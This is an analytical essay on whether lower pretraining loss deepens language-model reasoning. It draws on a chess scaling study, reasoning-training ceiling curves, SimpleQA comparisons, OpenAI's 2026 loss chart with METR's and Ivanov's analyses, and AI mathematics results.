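To find out how pretraining affects the benefit of reasoning training, researchers need to vary both. This is too expensive with large language models, so in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess. They pretrained networks of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human games from Lichess. Their 11 compute budgets, between 6.5 × 10¹⁶ and 6.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, gave runs of about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.

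The networks were tested on 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty. Each puzzle begins with the moves that led to a position, and the network has to find the best move. If it succeeds, the program plays the opponent's reply and the network must find the best move again. The network solves a puzzle only if it gets every move right.

After pretraining, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on 33,000 puzzles with written reasoning that consists only of chess moves. A pretrained network with 200 million parameters generated possible continuations of each game, and the networks learned to write out several of these before choosing the best. The researchers then gave the networks reasoning training on about 62,000 other puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a complete solution and 0 for anything else. They did this for 36 pretrained networks of four sizes.

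The two kinds of later training had different effects:

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions alone | Rose at every size | Rose at 20 and 50 million parameters; smaller gains at 200 and 680 million |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning | Lower than with solutions alone | Higher than with solutions alone at 200 and 680 million |
| Reasoning training after that | Rose substantially in every run | Rose at 20 million; nearly flat or slightly lower in larger networks |

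Networks with better pretraining kept their advantage through fine-tuning. Extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on reasoning training. These results fit the idea that pretraining widens the range of problems a model can sometimes solve, and that reasoning training makes it solve them more reliably.

Shen and colleagues summarized the results in one equation for the share of medium-hard puzzles solved on the first attempt:

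R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reasoning training. C_ref is a reference amount, 10²⁰ operations. The first term gives the score at that amount, and it rises as pretraining loss falls:

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reasoning-training compute. To check the equation, the researchers refitted it four times, leaving out one network size each time. In these fits, ten times more pretraining tokens raised the gain by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times more parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Better-pretrained networks therefore started higher and improved faster, and data mattered more than network size.

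A second curve in the study gives the score before reasoning training. Together, the two curves show what a modest fall in pretraining loss is worth:

| Pretraining loss | Score before reasoning training | Score after 10²⁰ operations of it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

The gain from reasoning training nearly doubles in percentage points, but in log-odds the two gains are much closer, at 0.90 and 1.02. Part of the increase therefore depends on the choice of measurement scale, as it did with GPT-4.5's own gain on AIME.

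The equation predicted the training curve of a left-out run to within about 2 percentage points, but the error rose to about 5 points when the researchers left out every run of the largest size. The equation is therefore a poor basis for predictions about networks many times larger.

For the smallest of the four sizes, 20 million parameters, Shen and colleagues could also estimate the score at which reasoning training would stop helping. Across ten networks with different amounts of pretraining, this ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and was higher for networks with lower pretraining loss. This is good evidence that pretraining affects how high a score later training can reach. But all ten networks were the same size, so the difference came entirely from more data.

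The researchers also examined how reasoning training changed move probabilities in a network with 50 million parameters. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that already had high probability. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the network's top three. In one puzzle, the pretrained network assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one, but after reasoning training the right move ranked first. On other hard puzzles, training reinforced a wrong move instead, which helps explain why pass@16 hardly rose.

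The networks' written reasoning came to include more and better candidate moves, but it did not extend further ahead. The networks still did poorly on lines of more than five moves.

To see whether the pattern extends beyond chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and saved 14 versions at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and reasoning training. Versions with more pretraining again reached higher scores and improved faster. This experiment varied only the amount of data, so it can't show what a larger model would have gained.

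The chess results also don't show whether the knowledge GPT-4.5 gained, such as names and dates, would improve reasoning after training. Shen and colleagues found that better prediction of human games leads to better reasoning after training, but they point out that reasoning in chess doesn't depend on knowledge of the world.

### The level at which training stops helping

Khatri and colleagues studied larger models and longer reasoning training, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time in total. They found that a model's score on new mathematics problems rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off:

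R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling was 61% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 71% for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token and has many more in total. Scout passed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the compute for reasoning training.

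The difference is well outside the margin of error, which Khatri and colleagues put at 2 points. But the two models differ in architecture as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The ceiling also rose without any change to the base model. Letting the 8-billion-parameter model write up to 32,000 tokens, instead of about 14,000, raised its ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, and so did using larger batches of problems. In an earlier version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, almost as much as the change from the small model to Scout. Pretraining alone therefore can't determine the ceiling, at least for the methods used so far.

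Estimates of a ceiling are also uncertain when a run stops well short of it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this curve and the simpler straight-line version that Shen and colleagues used. Both fitted the existing results almost perfectly. Their forecasts in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute already used, but forecasts for programming and planning varied more.

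### GPT-5 and the shift to post-training

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest case against a need for ever larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but says it did better on many useful tasks, including programming. If size had been the main obstacle to better reasoning, OpenAI could not have gotten better results with less compute.

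Factual recall did not improve in the same way. The table gives SimpleQA results without web search. The GPT-4.5 figures come from its launch, and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Model | Reasoning training | Correct | False | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | No | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 thinking | Yes | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | Yes | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 main | No | 46% | 47% | 7% |
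| GPT-4o | No | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | Yes | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | Yes | 11% | 31% | 58% |

Models marked "No" answer without a long chain of thought. GPT-4.5 answered more questions correctly than any version of GPT-5 in the table. Its 7.5-point lead over GPT-5 thinking is somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4o scored 38.2% at GPT-4.5's launch and 44% here. OpenAI says it used the latest versions of older models for comparison, which may explain the change. Even so, over six months OpenAI's models got much better at programming but showed no visible gain in recall over GPT-4.5.

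Epoch AI first explains OpenAI's choice in terms of cost. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for reasoning training meant that tripling post-training compute could improve performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could then cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining with the new methods gives the same performance as GPT-4.5's $200 million, with post-training still at $2 million.

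The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is also usually estimated at a factor of ten. By that estimate, reasoning training was worth about as much as the step, at a small fraction of the cost. Epoch AI warns that the estimate for reasoning training rests on limited data and depends on the benchmark. It clearly fails for SimpleQA, where reasoning training did not substitute for pretraining.

OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reasoning training needs many trial runs and carefully designed problems, and each trial takes longer and costs more with a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

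These reasons concern cost and timing, so OpenAI's decision doesn't suggest that GPT-4.5 would have responded badly to reasoning training. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs once it had learned to use the new methods at that scale. The elicitation account predicts that GPT-4.5 would have reasoned better than GPT-5 if it had received the same reasoning training, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

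### Very small reasoning models

Some models much smaller than GPT-4.5 reason well in mathematics. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) presents VibeThinker-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 80.3% on AIME 2024, more than twice GPT-4.5's score. If the outside guess of 1.4 trillion parameters per token for GPT-4.5 is right, VibeThinker is almost a thousand times smaller. But it scored only 46.7% on the hardest subset of GPQA's science questions, 20 to 40 points behind the leading models. Its developers suggest that small models may be inherently limited in general knowledge.

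A larger successor with 3 billion parameters did better on both. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports 97.1% on AIME 2026 and 72.9% on the same GPQA science questions in the model's best configuration. The science score is about the same as GPT-4.5's 71.4% but well below the best large models of 2026. A model apparently doesn't need vast knowledge to do well on GPQA, which is a weaker measure of recall than SimpleQA.

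OpenAI's o3-mini far outscored GPT-4.5 on AIME but fell far behind it on SimpleQA. Such results show that strong performance in competition mathematics does not require a very large model or broad factual knowledge.

Defenders of larger runs can reply that small models may owe much of their ability to large ones. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that had to be trained first. A small model's score does not show how well it would have done without such help. The small models' results also come mostly from problems whose answers a program can check. *VibeThinker-3B* limits its main claim to such tasks and does not present the model as a replacement for leading general-purpose ones.

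Chow and Gross-Whitaker give an economic reason why size may still matter for reasoning. Customers bring many kinds of problems, and a developer that relies on reasoning training has to provide suitable practice for each. Training in one area can also make a model worse in others. They add that small reasoning models write long chains of thought, which customers pay for. A larger model that needs fewer steps could eventually be cheaper, even on problems the small one can solve.

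## Whether lower pretraining loss has since brought deeper reasoning

In 2026 OpenAI trained base models that predict text much better than GPT-4.5's did, which makes it possible to test the five explanations. They disagree most about what such an improvement should do for reasoning:

| View | Effect of a lower loss before reasoning training | Effect after reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Human text sets a ceiling | Reasoning approaches the level that human text displays and stops there | Reasoning can pass that level, but because of trial and error, not the lower loss |
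| Reasoning did not lag | Steady improvement | Steady improvement |
| Facts need parameters, reasoning needs suitable text | Improvement only if the new text shows more worked reasoning | The same |
| One pass allows too few steps | Little improvement in immediate answers unless the network gets deeper | Improvement through longer and better written steps |
| Later training brings out hidden ability | Small visible improvement | Larger improvement than a weaker base model would get from the same training |

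Developers mostly publish scores for finished models, so the evidence from 2026 bears mainly on the last column.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss (log-perplexity) of the company's base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the approximate values he gave. The last column below converts each loss L into the typical probability of the actual next token, e^(−L).

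| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

These losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.97 because OpenAI measures them on its own source code, which is easier to predict than general text. The rise from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds over a passage. Lowering the loss by 0.15 makes an exact 100-token passage about 3 million (e¹⁵) times more probable.

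GPT-4.5 lay near GPT-5.5 on the chart, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, who also writes as thezvi.

OpenAI had been trying its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), solutions began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat when the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict better, and that other methods mostly make use of that intelligence. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Both positions are close to the elicitation view.

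Particular abilities have been linked to particular losses only after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 also doesn't specify what the new abilities will be.

### Similar losses and different abilities

Mowshowitz's reading of the chart gives two pairs of models with similar losses, where only one model in each pair had reasoning training:

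| | No reasoning training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss near GPT-4's | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
| Loss near GPT-4.5's | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5.5 |

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but their pretraining losses differed little. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. 虎嗅网 notes that reasoning models were approaching full marks on AIME by December 2024. A model can therefore learn to reason far better without a lower pretraining loss.

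This result counts against treating loss as a complete measure of intelligence. It fits two other views equally well. A base model of GPT-4's quality may already have had much unused ability, as the elicitation view holds, or trial and error may have added the ability, which would be consistent with the imitation ceiling.

OpenAI's pretraining could have improved even though the loss stayed flat. A developer can use better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. It can also add worked reasoning to the training text, which may improve a model's mathematics while leaving its loss on code unchanged. Magic found such a difference between NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's base models. GPT-5.2's base model may therefore have been better prepared for reasoning than GPT-4's.

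Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 also suggests, at a lower loss, that loss alone doesn't determine how well a model reasons. If it did, the two models should be roughly equal. But GPT-4.5 failed most of the AIME problems, while a user later got ChatGPT 5.5 to reproduce the disproof of a famous conjecture in geometry, according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*.

Comparing this pair is also the closest substitute for the missing experiment of giving GPT-4.5 itself reasoning training. The result fits the elicitation view's prediction, but the comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 had a newer base model, which may have reached its loss by training on more code, whereas GPT-4.5 relied on size.

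GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both have reasoning training, but OpenAI improved that training as well as lowering the pretraining loss, so comparing the two models would overstate how much the lower loss contributed.

### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate. The ratio depends on how the researchers fit the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

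If lower loss directly deepened reasoning, scores on tests of ability should also have started to climb faster when this sharp break occurred in early 2026. METR looked at two broad measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its own METR Capability Index, and neither shows a break at that time.

The ECI does show breaks at other times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was almost flat then. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that this was a later instance of the same effect of large-scale reasoning training. METR considers AI help with research a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

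Epoch AI also places the general acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but warns that within the same few months developers did more reinforcement learning, and models started writing out their reasoning and using more compute for each answer. One of Epoch AI's four measures, built from the WeirdML V2 programming test, shows no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Reasoning training may therefore have improved some kinds of problem-solving much more than others.

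On December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation for the missing break in early 2026. Techkoll reports that they believe models differ both in base-model loss and in how effectively they use many output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise test scores even when the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between these two factors.

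An ability index can keep rising at the same speed even if lower pretraining loss starts to contribute much more of the gain. In an invented example, the index rises by 10 points in both 2025 and 2026. Better use of written steps might supply 9 of the 2025 points and lower loss 1, while in 2026 the split might be 3 and 7.

Pachocki's observation that a chain of thought does not reduce the measured loss fits this account. The loss does not measure skill at using written steps, which mathematics depends on heavily. However, the account also requires that progress in using tokens happened to slow just as the loss began to fall faster. A simpler possibility is that better prediction of OpenAI's code brought little of the ability that the indices measure. Kinniment and her colleagues offered their account as a hypothesis, in a note that had received less review than METR's research reports.

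Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on December 4 with his company's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

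Kaplan also says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased Anthropic's ECI scores but hardly changed the loss. This agrees with the comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Kaplan's statement is more informative than an outsider's reading of a chart because Anthropic can see its models' losses and how they were trained. He still finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

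The faster fall does not necessarily come from larger runs. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those improvements in several larger runs in quick succession. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

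According to 虎嗅网, researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra also credited discussions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for key insights into pretraining. Better methods and more compute can both lower the loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate the two effects. Without that chart, the curve is evidence about better base models but only indirect evidence about bigger ones.

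### Ability at a fixed loss

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make it possible to measure loss and ability separately. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs and adjusted for differences in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. He then fitted an equation of the form

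ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c gives the yearly improvement among models whose base models have the same loss. It came to 6.9 ECI points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c is 52% of their yearly improvement, with a range of 35% to 75%. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

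The equation can't establish that lower loss accounts for the remaining 6.4 points a year. Developers who pretrain well may also be good at post-training, so some of the apparent effect of loss may come from post-training. The 6.4 points are also the difference between a figure for only the leading models (13.3) and one from all 19 models (6.9).

Even with these doubts, the study is evidence against both extreme positions. Among models built on equally good base models, later releases scored substantially higher over 18 months, so something besides pretraining loss was driving progress. Among models released at the same time, those with lower loss tended to score higher, which would be unexpected if reasoning training alone determined ability.

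The 52% may not hold elsewhere. OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at a nearly constant loss, and Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models. The figure also does not describe reasoning in particular, because a model can gain points on the ECI by knowing more or by reasoning better.

### Reasoning within a single pass

The most direct evidence that lower loss deepens reasoning comes from models that must answer without writing out any steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that lower base-model loss and some architecture changes improve this kind of reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between this kind of reasoning and base-model loss.

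This counts against the view that larger runs hardly improve reasoning because one forward pass allows too few steps. A better base model can apparently do more useful work in a single pass. It might identify an intermediate fact in an earlier layer, leaving more layers for the next lookup, as happened in the successful answers that Biran and colleagues traced.

The number of available steps may also have changed. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a network that sends its input through the same layers several times. Looping adds sequential computation without adding parameters. If the report is right, Astra's results would support the claim that depth matters, but they can't show what a lower loss would have done in a network of ordinary depth.

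Better reasoning within a forward pass should also help a model that writes out its steps, because each step can accomplish more or contain fewer errors. But the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to long written solutions, which also depend on planning and noticing mistakes.

### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI's test set is small, as the company admits, and comes from its own codebase. The small size is less of a problem for comparing models, because they all predict the same text. A few unusually hard files raise every model's loss, and that effect mostly cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. A larger sample of the same code would not correct for the test set's narrow subject matter.

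The philosopher Toby Ord raised this second problem. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code may have fallen more than their loss on other writing. Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters by measuring loss on code, web text and miscellaneous data. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed. This answers much of the objection for open models, but he could not run this check on OpenAI's models.

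Ord also worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz considers this possible but doubtful. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer fits more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse.

The effect could be large compared with the differences on the chart. If the newer tokens hold 5% more text on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a measured loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and a newer model measured at 0.91 would correspond to about 0.87 on the old scale. GPT-5.2's base model would then be clearly better than GPT-4's, and less of its advantage in reasoning would have come from later training. The old trend would also be steeper, making the break in 2026 less sharp. But an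 uncorrected change in 2024 would not explain the fall within 2026.

Loss on source code is also a poor measure of factual recall. Learning millions of birthdays and award winners would not help a model predict OpenAI's code. The chart may therefore barely reflect GPT-4.5's broad knowledge, and its similar loss to GPT-5.5 does not mean that the two have learned the same number of facts. A direct test of knowledge versus reasoning would need the loss on several kinds of text and scores for the base models.

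A more general weakness is that loss can, in principle, be a poor measure of ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do occur, but it could still be extremely capable. Real models are far less extreme, but small differences in loss between models with different training data can still mislead.

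### Mathematics in 2026 and the imitation ceiling

The mathematical results of 2026 put pressure on the claim that human text limits what models can do. In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had resisted mathematicians for 80 years. The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. As OpenAI explains, points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best construction known before, a rescaled grid, gives

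n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The exponent sinks towards 1 as n grows. Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and the model found that one could.

Fields Medalist Tim Gowers called the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*.

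OpenAI's Astra later produced larger results, solving ten major open problems before its release. Mowshowitz lists them in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. They include the existence of non-sofic groups (a central question in group theory) and exponentially better limits on the size of certain error-correcting codes. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, with about 17 million lines of computer-checked proof.

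None of these theorems was in the text the models learned from, so models built on human text can go beyond what people have written, at least in mathematics. These results don't refute the narrower claim that imitation alone can't do so, because all these models also had reasoning training. Silver and Sutton had expected trial and error to produce superhuman results, and Sutton had already exempted mathematics from his doubts about language models.

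Defenders of the ceiling have more trouble explaining the timing. OpenAI's researchers had been giving open problems to models for more than a year, and reasoning models existed throughout, but solutions started to arrive when the pretraining loss reached a new low. There is no obvious reason for that timing if better imitation could no longer help. On the elicitation view, a better base model would sometimes find the right step on problems where earlier models never did, and reasoning training could then build on those successes.

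But reasoning training also improved during that year, and because errors compound, a modest gain in reliability per step can make a long proof achievable. Better pretraining, better reasoning training or both could have produced that gain. To find out how much each contributed, OpenAI would have to give an older and a newer base model the same reasoning training and test both on the same problems.

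The loss curve weakens another part of the ceiling argument, Silver and Sutton's view in 2025 that developers were running out of text that could improve a strong model. OpenAI's loss on code fell faster after that than before. Either models still had a lot to learn from existing text, or developers had found useful new text, some of it perhaps written by models with reasoning training. If models did write some of it, the lower pretraining loss would partly reflect what earlier models had learned by trial and error.

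Mathematicians disagree about how much originality the unit distance result required. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the belief that the conjecture was true held people back. She says the experts who studied the model's answer could have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the solution as a fairly straightforward approach that used existing tools but that nobody had tried. It quotes Litt as guessing that the model "got lucky" with a case experts had missed.

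On that reading, the result came from combining known methods, and broad knowledge may have contributed as much as deep reasoning. A model trained on many branches of mathematics can try a tool from one branch on a problem in another, and it may not rule out directions that specialists consider hopeless. Breadth and depth would then be less separate than GPT-4.5's test scores suggested. Luck is also a less convincing explanation after ten results in different fields and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

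GPT-5.5's base loss was close to GPT-4.5's, so ChatGPT 5.5's reproduction of the unit distance result suggests that a base model of roughly that quality can carry out the argument once it has reasoning training. However, the user already knew the answer, and The Intrinsic Perspective indicates that the conversation included some hinting. Following an argument towards a known result is much easier than discovering that the accepted belief is false. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the newer model was important mainly because it made such discoveries easier. If he is right, the newer model mainly improved the odds of finding an argument that GPT-5.5 could sometimes complete with help.
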